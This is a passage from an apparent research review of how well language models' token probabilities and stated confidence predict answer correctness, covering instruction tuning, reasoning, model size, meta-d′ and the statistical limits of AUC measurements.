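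The further training also used material from the same seven tests, including examples of self-judgement, and the experiment did not compare a base model with a tuned one. The results therefore show that supervised training on a task can improve confidence on that task, but not that instruction tuning does so in general.

The same study shows that scores can cluster near 0 and 1 and still have a fairly high AUC. A system looked up extra documents for a trivia question whenever the model's confidence in its first answer was below a cut-off. With the original model, raising the cut-off from 0.1 to 0.9 increased the share of questions that triggered a search only from 25.0% to 30.6%, so the system's operators had almost no choice of how often to search. Only about 6% of the scores lay between those cut-offs, yet the AUC for all the original scores on these questions was 0.829. After supervised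 fine-tuning, about 82% of the scores lay in that range, and the AUC was 0.908.

### Models that keep giving the same answer

Crowding does more damage to scores that depend on variation among a model's answers. A common measure of uncertainty is how much the answers differ when a model is asked the same question several times. Liu (2026), in *The Alignment Tax*, drew ten answers to each of 790 TruthfulQA questions and grouped answers with similar wording. On 40% of the questions, all ten answers fell into one group. The score is then the same whether the repeated answer is right or wrong, so its AUC on those questions must be 0.500. The average entropy of the token probabilities, which requires only one answer, still had an AUC of 0.603 on the same questions.

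To test whether tuning was responsible, Liu compared the base and tuned versions of Qwen3-14B on 200 questions. The share of questions with a single group of answers was 1.0% for the base model and 28.5% for the tuned one. The share was much lower for other tuned models, at 5.5% for a small Llama model and 1.0% for Mistral-7B. In one series of models from the same base, it rose from 0% to 1.5% after supervised fine-tuning and to 4.0% after DPO. In another series, it was only 0.5% at the end of training.

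The share also depends on how Liu groups the answers. Grouping them by meaning instead of wording raised it from 40% to 79% on the full set. In a test with 50 questions, the share fell from 32% to 8% when the limit on answer length rose from 40 to 200 tokens, but Liu reports 33.5% at 200 tokens for a larger set.

A tuned model can give the same answer ten times while its token probabilities still differ between questions, so those probabilities can still help predict correctness. In Liu's study, they did so only weakly. Over all 790 questions, token entropy had an AUC of 0.599, compared with 0.548 for the variety of answers. On school maths problems, token entropy had an AUC of about 0.72, but response length did better, at 0.849. Liu measured the entropy of whole responses rather than the probability of one fixed answer, such as "no" in the garden-path study.

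### Where in the prompt the probability is read

A tuned model's probability for an answer also depends on the text before the answer, even if the answer stays the same. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, had five tuned models answer short questions from each of four datasets. They kept each answer and its right-or-wrong label fixed, then computed the answer's probability after different prompts. Any change in the AUC therefore came from the probabilities alone.

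| Prompt before the answer | Average AUC |
|---|---|
| The question alone, reply starting with "Answer:" | 0.549 |
| The same, with an instruction to give only a short guess | 0.722 |
| The original prompt, which asked for a guess and a stated confidence | 0.757 |

Putting "Answer:" at the end of the user's message instead of the start of the reply gave an AUC of 0.568, so the position of the label mattered little. The AUC was higher with the original prompt than with this version in all 20 combinations. The same was true of the larger models tested, which had up to 72 billion parameters.

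Rescaling the probabilities doesn't change the AUC, so the prompt must have changed how the answers rank by probability. A likely reason is that chat models tend to reply in full sentences, which makes the probability of a short answer such as "Canberra" depend partly on style. Asking for only a short guess removes much of this influence, so the differences in probability between items better reflect the model's uncertainty about the answer.

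The prompt can change whether a model looks underconfident or overconfident. After the bare question, the average probability was 0.149, and the models looked underconfident in 18 of the 20 combinations. After the original prompt, the average probability for the same answers was 0.732, and the models looked overconfident in all 20.

Base models had a higher AUC with the original prompt in only 9 of 20 combinations. This fits the idea that tuning creates much of the sensitivity, since base models have not learned to reply like an assistant. But base models often ignored the requested format, and Kim and Kang had to discard those answers. They kept more than 90% of the questions for the two Qwen models but only 12% to 37% for the other three, so the remaining answers may be unusual.

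The effect is smaller when the prompt fixes the form of the answer. With lettered options, the choice of prompt changed the difference in AUC between token probability and stated confidence by only 0.043 on average, compared with 0.189 in the main experiment. The garden-path study allowed only "Yes" or "No" and gave worked examples, so its probabilities are probably less affected than those of free-form answers. A comparison of base and tuned models should still use more than one prompt, because a prompt that suits one version better could create a difference in AUC unrelated to what the models understand.

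### Rewording in a base model and a chat model

Cox and colleagues made the most direct comparison of how a base model and its tuned version respond to rewording. They used the 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 and Llama 2 Chat, which had undergone RLHF, and 1,000 questions from each of two sets, TriviaQA and Natural Questions. For each question they drew twelve answers and measured how widely the meanings were spread. They drew all twelve from one wording, or divided them among up to six wordings. The table shows how well this spread predicted whether an answer was right:

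| Twelve answers from | TriviaQA: base / chat | Natural Questions: base / chat |
|---|---|---|
| One wording | 0.875 / 0.792 | 0.778 / 0.681 |
| Six wordings, two answers each | 0.881 / 0.836 | 0.779 / 0.731 |

With one wording, the chat model's AUC was 0.08 to 0.10 lower than the base model's, so here tuning was associated with worse ranking, in addition to any loss of calibration. Using six wordings recovered about half of the difference. It barely changed the base model's AUC, which suggests that the base model's answers to one wording were already representative of its answers to the others.

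The researchers also split the spread into differences between wordings and differences between repeated answers to the same wording. With two wordings and six answers to each, wording accounted for 38.0% of the chat model's spread on TriviaQA and 34.0% of the base model's. On Natural Questions, the shares were 32.1% and 25.5%. Even for a model unaffected by wording, the share would be about 16.7%, because averages of six random answers differ by chance. The chat model was more sensitive to wording in every setup, but with six wordings the two models differed by only about one percentage point.

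Cox and colleagues tested only one pair of models, from 2023, and based the score on sampled answers rather than token probabilities. Liu's results show that tuning can damage that kind of score especially badly. Cox and colleagues also pooled answers across wordings to predict correctness. They didn't test whether the score from one wording predicts a correct answer to another, so their experiment doesn't provide the AUC for reworded questions that earlier studies left out.

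### Answer probabilities after a long derivation

Many tuned models now learn to write out their reasoning before they answer. This changes what the probability of the answer means. Let r stand for one possible derivation. The probability of answer a to question q, before the model has reasoned, is an average over all the derivations it might write:

P(a | q) = Σ P(r | q) × P(a | q, r)

Software that reads the probability at the end gets only the last factor, for the one derivation that the model wrote. Suppose 60% of a model's derivations lead to A and 40% to B, and the model always gives 0.99 to the answer its derivation supports. The chosen-answer probability is then always 0.99, because the answer fits the derivation. The chance that the model would reach A again is the probability of A before any reasoning, which is 0.6 × 0.99 + 0.4 × 0.01, or about 0.60.

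Experiments fit this account. *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) reports that token confidence is 3% to 20% higher in the final answer than in the reasoning before it, because the model has already reached a conclusion by then. *Multiple Choice Questions* (2025) tested seven models on questions from 57 subjects and found that reasoning before answering raised the probability of the chosen answer. The rise was larger when the answer was wrong, and calibration got worse.

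Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, compared answers given with and without reasoning by the same model, using two Qwen3 models that can do both. In the 8-billion-parameter model, a higher answer probability predicted a right answer when reasoning was off (AUC above 0.5) and a wrong one when it was on (AUC below 0.5). Because both modes use the same trained model, the comparison isolates the effect of writing a derivation, not the effect of the training that taught the model to write one.

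Averaging over several derivations, as the formula suggests, only partly solves the problem. Althoubi sampled eight answers to each of 1,171 problems and calculated how often two wrong answers to the same problem agreed. Wrong answers agreed more often with reasoning on in all ten comparisons. On a set of advanced maths problems, the smaller model's probability of agreement rose from 0.38 to 0.51. A model that reasons can therefore reach the same wrong answer repeatedly, and it will then appear certain of that answer.

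A model's reasoning may signal errors better than its answer does. *When Thinking Hurts* (2026) tested models on questions about pictures and looked only at cases where they answered "yes". The entropy of the answer ranked errors worse than chance, with a 95% interval for the AUC of 0.386 to 0.478. The entropy of the reasoning had an AUC of 0.786, and the length of the reasoning did nearly as well.

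### Confidence before and after reasoning

Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026) argue in *CALIBER* that a model's confidence before reasoning and its confidence afterwards are different quantities. Before reasoning, a model can only estimate how often it would solve the problem, while afterwards it can estimate whether a particular answer is right. They trained models to state both estimates, rewarding the first for matching the success rate over several attempts and the second for matching whether the answer given was correct.

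They also trained models with a reward for correct answers alone. On held-out maths problems, this had the following effect on stated confidence:

| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters, before | 76.1% | 0.208 | 0.644 |
| After training on correctness alone | 78.9% | 0.211 | 0.502 |
| 30 billion parameters, before | 75.1% | 0.137 | 0.609 |
| After training on correctness alone | 83.3% | 0.162 | 0.528 |

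Here the calibration error changed little while the AUC fell almost to chance, which is nearly the reverse of the first example in this section. The AUC probably fell because of ties, with many answers given the same stated confidence. After training, the smaller model was wrong on 21.1% of problems and had a calibration error of 0.211. The two figures match, as they would if its stated confidence were about 100% on every problem. The larger model's figures, 16.7% and 0.162, are also close. The training did not reward the stated confidence, so the models were not penalized for giving a constant number.

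Rewarding the model's stated confidence as well reversed this decline. When the smaller model was trained to state its confidence both before and after reasoning, its confidence after reasoning had an AUC of 0.806 and a calibration error of 0.028. However, a low calibration error alone does not show that a model's confidence separates its correct answers from its wrong ones. Another method, which trained the larger model to state its confidence only before reasoning, had a calibration error of 0.023 but an AUC of 0.508, which is close to chance.

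Without special training, confidence also tends to be more informative after a model answers than before. In *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models*, Kale (2026) asked GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and five open models for their confidence before and after answering. The estimates made after answering usually had a lower calibration error and a higher AUC, with the largest gains in mathematics, where working through the problem reveals the most. For the open models, simple classifiers using internal values predicted correctness better than stated confidence at both stages, so the internal values contained information that was missing from the stated confidence.

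These two studies used stated confidence, and token probabilities may behave differently. Confidence after reasoning applies to one answer, including any mistake in its derivation, and that mistake may not recur in another task. Confidence before reasoning applies to the question as a whole, so it might predict correctness on other tasks better, even though it is worse at judging the current answer, but neither study tested this.

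### Access to commercial models' probabilities

Published accounts conflict on whether current commercial models still provide token probabilities. Kale treats GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 as offering only stated confidence, while Liu says that OpenAI's and Anthropic's APIs provide token probabilities. Earlier studies obtained them from some OpenAI and Google models, but newer models from those companies may not provide them. Researchers need to check the documentation for each model.

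If a model always reasons first, even an outsider with access can read only the probability after the derivation.

### From the same task to a different one

All the AUCs in this section, including those from the rewording experiments, measure how well a score predicts whether an answer to the same question is correct. For predicting correctness on a different task, the only evidence on tuning is from the garden-path study, which says, without giving figures, that tuning had little effect on the AUC.

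That remark is compatible with a real loss. Suppose tuning weakened the link between a model's score and its ability as much as it appeared to in Llama 2 on TriviaQA, where the AUC fell from 0.875 to 0.792. Under the earlier formula relating AUC to correlation, the correlation would shrink by about a fifth. An AUC of 0.696 for predicting paraphrases would then fall to about 0.66, a drop too small to detect in one pair of models.

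Tuning could also raise the AUC on a second task by making the outcome less noisy. A base model may parse a sentence correctly but fail to paraphrase it because it doesn't follow the instruction. If tuning removes such failures, the remaining ones depend more on the parse, and the answer probabilities would predict them better even if tuning left those probabilities unchanged.

Researchers could separate the two effects by testing how well the base model's answer probabilities and the tuned model's own probabilities each predict whether the tuned model's paraphrases are correct. Both would be tested on the same outcomes, so DeLong's paired test would apply. If the base model's probabilities predicted better, tuning would have made the score less useful for that task. The garden-path study included base and tuned versions from three model families, so its records may already contain the data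 for this comparison.

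## What model size and accuracy change

Answer probabilities usually separate right answers from wrong ones better in larger and more accurate language models. This finding concerns the same questions that the probabilities came from, and a model's AUC can rise with its accuracy even if it gets no better at judging its own answers. Model size made little difference in the garden-path study, which used the probability to predict whether a paraphrase was correct.

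### Fourteen chat models on five tests

In 2024, Plaut and colleagues tested 14 chat models, 12 of them open and two from OpenAI, on five sets of multiple-choice questions. They put some 21,400 questions to each model in two phrasings. For each question set and phrasing, they measured how well the chosen-answer probability separated right from wrong answers, then averaged the ten AUCs. The table shows eight of the models:

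| Model | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon 7B | 29.1% | 0.518 |
| Llama 2 7B | 40.6% | 0.573 |
| Llama 2 70B | 58.3% | 0.694 |
| Llama 3 8B | 58.6% | 0.712 |
| SOLAR 10.7B | 67.2% | 0.599 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 67.3% | 0.757 |
| Llama 3 70B | 78.4% | 0.817 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 86.6% | 0.855 |

Across all 14 models, the correlation between AUC and accuracy was 0.83. But SOLAR and GPT-3.5 Turbo had very different AUCs despite being equally accurate. The two phrasings gave similar results.

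The correlation with the number of parameters was weaker, at 0.58 (p = 0.05) for the 12 open models. Larger models tend to be more accurate, and holding accuracy constant in the published averages reduces the correlation with size to about 0.3. Twelve models are too few to distinguish that from zero. Llama 3 8B had about the same accuracy and AUC as Llama 2 70B, with roughly a ninth of the parameters. Plaut and colleagues likewise suggested that extra parameters may help only by making a model more capable.

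Calibration error was not clearly related to accuracy (r = −0.21, p = 0.47), and most of the models were overconfident. The researchers therefore expected future chat models to get better at ranking their answers but not at calibration.

They also tested whether the probabilities could help a model decide when not to answer. A right answer earned 1 point, an abstention 0, and a wrong answer cost either 1 or 2 points. The model abstained when its chosen-answer probability was below a cut-off, which the researchers set using only 20 questions with known answers. The scores below are points per 100 questions:

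| Model | Penalty 1: always answers / may abstain | Penalty 2: always answers / may abstain |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 16.6 / 21.4 | −25.1 / 7.7 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34.5 / 38.8 | 1.7 / 27.0 |
| Llama 3 70B | 56.8 / 56.8 | 35.2 / 46.5 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 73.3 / 73.6 | 60.0 / 65.2 |

GPT-4 Turbo had the highest AUC but gained little from abstaining. With a penalty of 1, answering is worthwhile whenever the chance of being right is above one half, and a model that is right 87% of the time probably falls below that on few questions. With a penalty of 2, the threshold rises to two thirds, so abstaining helps more. A high AUC is therefore most useful when the model makes many mistakes or when the penalty for mistakes is high.

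### Larger comparisons since 2024

Tao, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models*, tested 80 models on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with up to ten options per question. Their token score was the length-corrected probability of the whole reply, including a short explanation, so it reflects the answer less directly than the probability of a letter does. The Qwen3 family gives the cleanest view of size, because its models had similar training. Each cell shows accuracy and AUC:

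| Parameters | Base model | Tuned, reasoning off | Tuned, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 27.5% / 0.575 | 24.8% / 0.570 | 41.5% / 0.713 |
| 1.7 billion | 37.4% / 0.560 | 39.9% / 0.616 | 69.5% / 0.786 |
| 4 billion | 52.6% / 0.573 | 52.9% / 0.654 | 76.6% / 0.808 |
| 8 billion | 55.6% / 0.565 | 58.7% / 0.572 | 84.0% / 0.785 |
| 14 billion | 59.3% / 0.595 | 63.2% / 0.700 | 82.9% / 0.809 |
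| 32 billion | – | 69.7% / 0.688 | 84.1% / 0.791 |

Among the base models, accuracy doubled while the AUC barely changed. Among the tuned models with reasoning off, the AUC rose with size, except for a sharp drop at 8 billion parameters. With reasoning on, the AUC stopped rising after the second or third size. The researchers discarded replies that did not follow the requested format, up to 5,000 of about 12,000 for the smallest model, so the top row covers only the questions it answered in that format.

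Tao and colleagues concluded that larger models generally have more reliable scores, but that high accuracy doesn't guarantee reliable scores. GPT-4.1 nano answered 63.5% of questions correctly, compared with 79.1% for GPT-4.1, yet its AUC was slightly higher (0.698 compared with 0.684). Their main example of a reliable model with only moderate accuracy, the largest Qwen3 model with reasoning, is less convincing. The paper's text gives its accuracy as 67%, but the full results list 88.0%, one of the highest figures in the study.

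AUC rose with model size in two other comparisons. *Comparing Uncertainty Measurement and Mitigation Methods for Large Language Models* (2025) reports higher AUCs for GPT-4 and GPT-4o than for models such as Qwen2.5 7B, though these models differ in much more than size. *SELFDOUBT* (2026) scores a model's written reasoning by how often the model hedges and checks its work. The AUC of this score rose from 0.775 for a model with 4 billion parameters to 0.841 for one with 120 billion.

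The relation can disappear when models are about equally large. *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (Cacioli, 2026) tested four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on 8,000 factual questions. On the trivia questions, the least accurate model (47.8%) had the highest AUC, 0.847, and the most accurate (62.7%) had the lowest, 0.760. The rank correlation between accuracy and how informative the token probabilities were was −0.80 on trivia and 0.00 on a second set of questions. With only four models, a random ordering would give a correlation at least as strong as −0.80, in either direction, a third of the time.

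An earlier version of Cacioli's paper reported a perfect inverse relation, but its grading program had missed 53% of one model's correct answers and 26% of another's, mostly because it failed to detect correct answers inside longer sentences. Correcting the grading raised the wordiest model's accuracy by 13.3 percentage points and lowered its AUC from 0.855 to 0.792. A grader can therefore distort comparisons between models if it treats their styles differently, even when it treats all answers from any one model alike.

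The pattern that Plaut and colleagues found has held between weak and strong models, but it is unreliable among models of similar strength. Their calibration result has held up less well. In the tuned Qwen3 models with reasoning off, calibration error fell from 0.579 to 0.149 as size increased. Li and colleagues instead found that calibration error rose with accuracy (correlation 0.76). This may be partly because they used equal numbers of right and wrong answers. More accurate models tend to be more confident, which looks like overconfidence when only half of the answers included are right.

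### How accuracy raises the AUC by itself

When a model guesses at random, nothing distinguishes its right answers from its wrong ones, so the AUC must be about 0.5. Fleming and Lau (2014), in *How to measure metacognition*, make this point about people who perform a task at chance level. Falcon 7B was close to that level, with 29.1% of its answers correct on questions that mostly had four options.

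Signal detection theory, a standard tool in the psychology of perception, extends the argument to better performers. Suppose every question has two equally likely options and the model receives one number as evidence. The number is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. Its mean is above zero when the first option is right and equally far below zero when the second is right. The distance between the two means, called d′ ("d-prime"), measures ability on the task. The model picks the first option if the number is positive and the second if it is negative, and its confidence increases with the number's distance from zero.

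Such a model uses all its evidence to judge its answers, so its self-assessment is as good as it can be at any level of ability. Its accuracy is a = Φ(d′/2), and its AUC is:

AUC = 1 − [Φ(−d′/√2) − (1 − a)²] / [2a(1 − a)]

| Accuracy | d′ | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.51 | 0.58 |
| 70% | 1.05 | 0.67 |
| 80% | 1.68 | 0.76 |
| 90% | 2.56 | 0.86 |
| 95% | 3.29 | 0.92 |

The AUC rises because the evidence behind right answers gets further from zero as it strengthens, while errors still happen mostly when the evidence is near zero. In this range, ten more points of accuracy add about 0.09 to the AUC. Across the 14 chat models, the same gain in accuracy went with an increase of only about 0.05. The rise that Plaut and colleagues found is therefore no steeper than greater ability alone could produce, though the comparison is loose because most of the questions had more than two options and real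 questions vary in difficulty.

The same reasoning may explain their most puzzling result. On WinoGrande, where the model has to decide which of two nouns fits a gap in a sentence, the average AUC was only 0.579, compared with 0.666 to 0.719 on the other four sets. Average accuracy was 59.3%, barely better than the 50% expected from guessing, and at that accuracy the formula above gives an AUC of 0.58. Plaut and colleagues suspected instead that the questions were designed to trick models. They did not think WinoGrande was harder in general, because average accuracy was about the same on HellaSwag, at 58.3%. But HellaSwag questions have four options, so guessing gets only 25%. GPT-4 Turbo still reached an AUC of 0.777 on WinoGrande.

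### Correcting for ability with meta-d′

Psychologists have long known about this problem and usually solve it with a measure called meta-d′. Meta-d′ is the d′ that an ideal observer would need to produce the confidence ratings someone gave to their right and wrong answers. Dividing meta-d′ by the actual d′ gives the M-ratio. A value of 1 means the confidence ratings reflect all the information behind the answers, and a lower value means some of it was lost.

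A model can have a high AUC but a low M-ratio, as a small medical experiment shows. In *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning*, Nazzal (2026) asked GPT-4.1 nano to decide whether invented patients had an Alzheimer-type disorder or cognitive problems related to depression, and to state its confidence. The model chose Alzheimer's in 86.4% of the cases where that was right and 0.9% of those where it was wrong (after a standard correction for small samples). Converting these rates to positions on a normal curve gives d′ = 1.098 − (−2.366) = 3.46. The AUC was 0.876, which many papers would call excellent, but meta-d′ was only 1.07, so the M-ratio was 1.07/3.46 = 0.31. The model's confidence reflected much less information than its diagnoses did. Nazzal treats the ratio as exploratory because the model made only seven errors.

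*Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (Servajean and Servajean, 2026) used far more data. It tested GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral Medium on three tasks: judging whether a text was positive or negative, whether a sentence came from speech or writing, and whether someone had deleted a "the" from it. Each model judged 10,000 or 20,000 sentences per task and rated its confidence from 1 to 5. The M-ratios ranged from about 0.65 to 0.90. AUC had a rank correlation of 0.9 with d′. For GPT-5 and DeepSeek, the AUC differed significantly between tasks but the M-ratio did not, so those differences in AUC mostly reflected how easy the task was. DeepSeek had a higher AUC but a lower M-ratio when judging sentiment than Mistral had when judging speech and writing.

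Servajean and Servajean note recent evidence that the M-ratio isn't fully independent of ability or of a general tendency to give high or low confidence ratings. But *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition* (Rahnev, 2025) found no measure that clearly outperformed the M-ratio. All the measures that didn't correct for task performance depended strongly on task performance, and so did one that divided the AUC by its expected value.

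These experiments used stated confidence, and the choice of rating scale can affect the result, a question that Dai (2026) examined in *Rescaling confidence*. Token probabilities avoid the problem of scale, but meta-d′ also requires a choice between two alternatives. Cacioli explains that a free-form answer offers no such choice. If researchers substitute "correct" and "incorrect" for the two alternatives, they calculate d′ and meta-d′ from the same table, and the ratio comes out near 1 whatever the model does. Cacioli instead measured how much of the uncertainty about correctness the token probability removes:

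Information ratio = I(correctness; confidence) / H(correctness)

H is the entropy of the right-or-wrong record, and I is the information that confidence provides about that record. The ratio I/H ranged from 0.151 to 0.300 across the four models on trivia. It doesn't assume normal curves, but it ranked the models in the same order as the AUC. It corrects for the share of right answers, not for the strength of the evidence behind them, so it doesn't replace the M-ratio.

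No published measure does the same for a second task. Meta-d′ describes confidence in a decision already made, whereas writing a paraphrase is a new task. Meta-d′ also can't be calculated for the garden-path questions about misreadings, because their correct answer is always "no" and d′ requires some questions whose answer is "yes".

### Why size may not matter for paraphrases

Amouyal and colleagues report that model size had little effect on how well the answer probability predicted whether paraphrases were correct. This need not conflict with the multiple-choice results, where the probabilities predicted whether the model's answer to the same question was correct. In that case, stronger evidence improves both the answer and the model's confidence in it, and the AUC rises, as in the table above. A larger model may separate right from wrong answers better even if its reading of the question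 matches the reading behind its paraphrase no more closely. Researchers could check this by using each model's chosen-answer probability to predict whether it answers the garden-path questions themselves correctly. If that AUC rises with size while the AUC for paraphrases stays flat, the results likely differ because the probabilities are predicting different outcomes.

Another possible explanation is the narrow range of sentences. If larger models have a higher AUC mainly because they are more accurate, size should have no effect on sentences where they are no more accurate. In their later comparison of 31 models, Amouyal and colleagues found no clear trend in accuracy with size on any of seven difficult sentence structures. On plausible garden-path sentences, a Llama model with 11 billion parameters gave the keyed answer 47% of the time, and one with 90 billion gave it only 25% of the time.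 For Qwen3, the figures were 36% at 0.6 billion parameters and 12% at 14 billion. Researchers could test this explanation by comparing the AUC with each model's accuracy on the sentences instead of its size, or by adding structures on which larger models do better.

The study may also have missed a real effect of size. Suppose the models' true AUCs have a standard deviation of 0.03 and a correlation of 0.58 with size, as in the multiple-choice tests. If each AUC has a standard error of 0.039, as it would with 50 failed paraphrases, the expected correlation falls to 0.35. With 30 models, a correlation must reach about 0.36 to be statistically significant, so the study would miss the effect about half the time. Larger models may also have failed on fewer sentences, which would make their AUCs the least certain.

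The published summary can support only a flat result with wide intervals, which fits all of these explanations. Showing that size has no effect would require a more precise experiment. Every model would have to fail often enough, on sentences that range widely in difficulty, to rule out a rise as large as the one in the multiple-choice tests.

### Strong models and the shortage of failures

The better a model is, the harder its AUC is to measure, because the AUC compares successes with failures. The table applies the standard error formula to 228 sentences, the number in the garden-path study, and an AUC of 0.70:

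| Failed paraphrases | Standard error | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.038 | 0.63 to 0.77 |
| 20 | 0.053 | 0.60 to 0.80 |
| 10 | 0.073 | 0.56 to 0.84 |
| 5 | 0.101 | 0.50 to 0.90 |

With five failures, the interval runs from no relation to a very strong one. Adding sentences that the model paraphrases correctly barely narrows it, because the standard error with five failures is at least 0.098, however many successes there are. If a model fails on 5 of 228 sentences, it would take about 2,300 sentences of the same kind to get 50 failures.

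Nazzal's experiment is an extreme case of this problem. GPT-5.5 made no errors in 108 diagnoses, so its AUC is undefined, although its confidence still varied with the strength of the evidence. GPT-4.1 mini made four errors and had an AUC of 0.786, with an interval of roughly 0.61 to 0.96. The AUCs of the three other models that had one all fall within that interval, so ranking these models by AUC would mean little.

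Grading errors add to the problem. If a program wrongly marks 1% of 228 paraphrases and the model really fails on five, about two of the seven recorded failures are successes. The earlier formula for labelling errors then gives a measured AUC of about 0.71 when the true AUC is 0.80. A person could check every recorded failure of a strong model in a few minutes, which would remove most of this error.

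Garden-path sentences have stayed difficult longer than most other structures. At low reasoning effort, GPT-5 averaged 93.7% on the three other kinds of structure in the follow-up study but only 46.8% on four kinds of garden path. At high effort, it scored between 81% and 94% on the garden paths, with about 19 wrong answers in 165 sentences. These scores are for answers to questions, and paraphrases may be wrong less often.

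Researchers who want to compare strong and weak models therefore need harder sentences for the strong ones. Psychologists often adjust a task until everyone gets about the same share right, which also removes most of the effect of ability on the AUC. To do this with paraphrases, researchers could use longer sentences or combine several ambiguities until each model fails on perhaps a quarter of the sentences. They should set the difficulty with one group of sentences and measure the AUC on another, because sentences chosen because a model failed on them will include some that it failed by chance.
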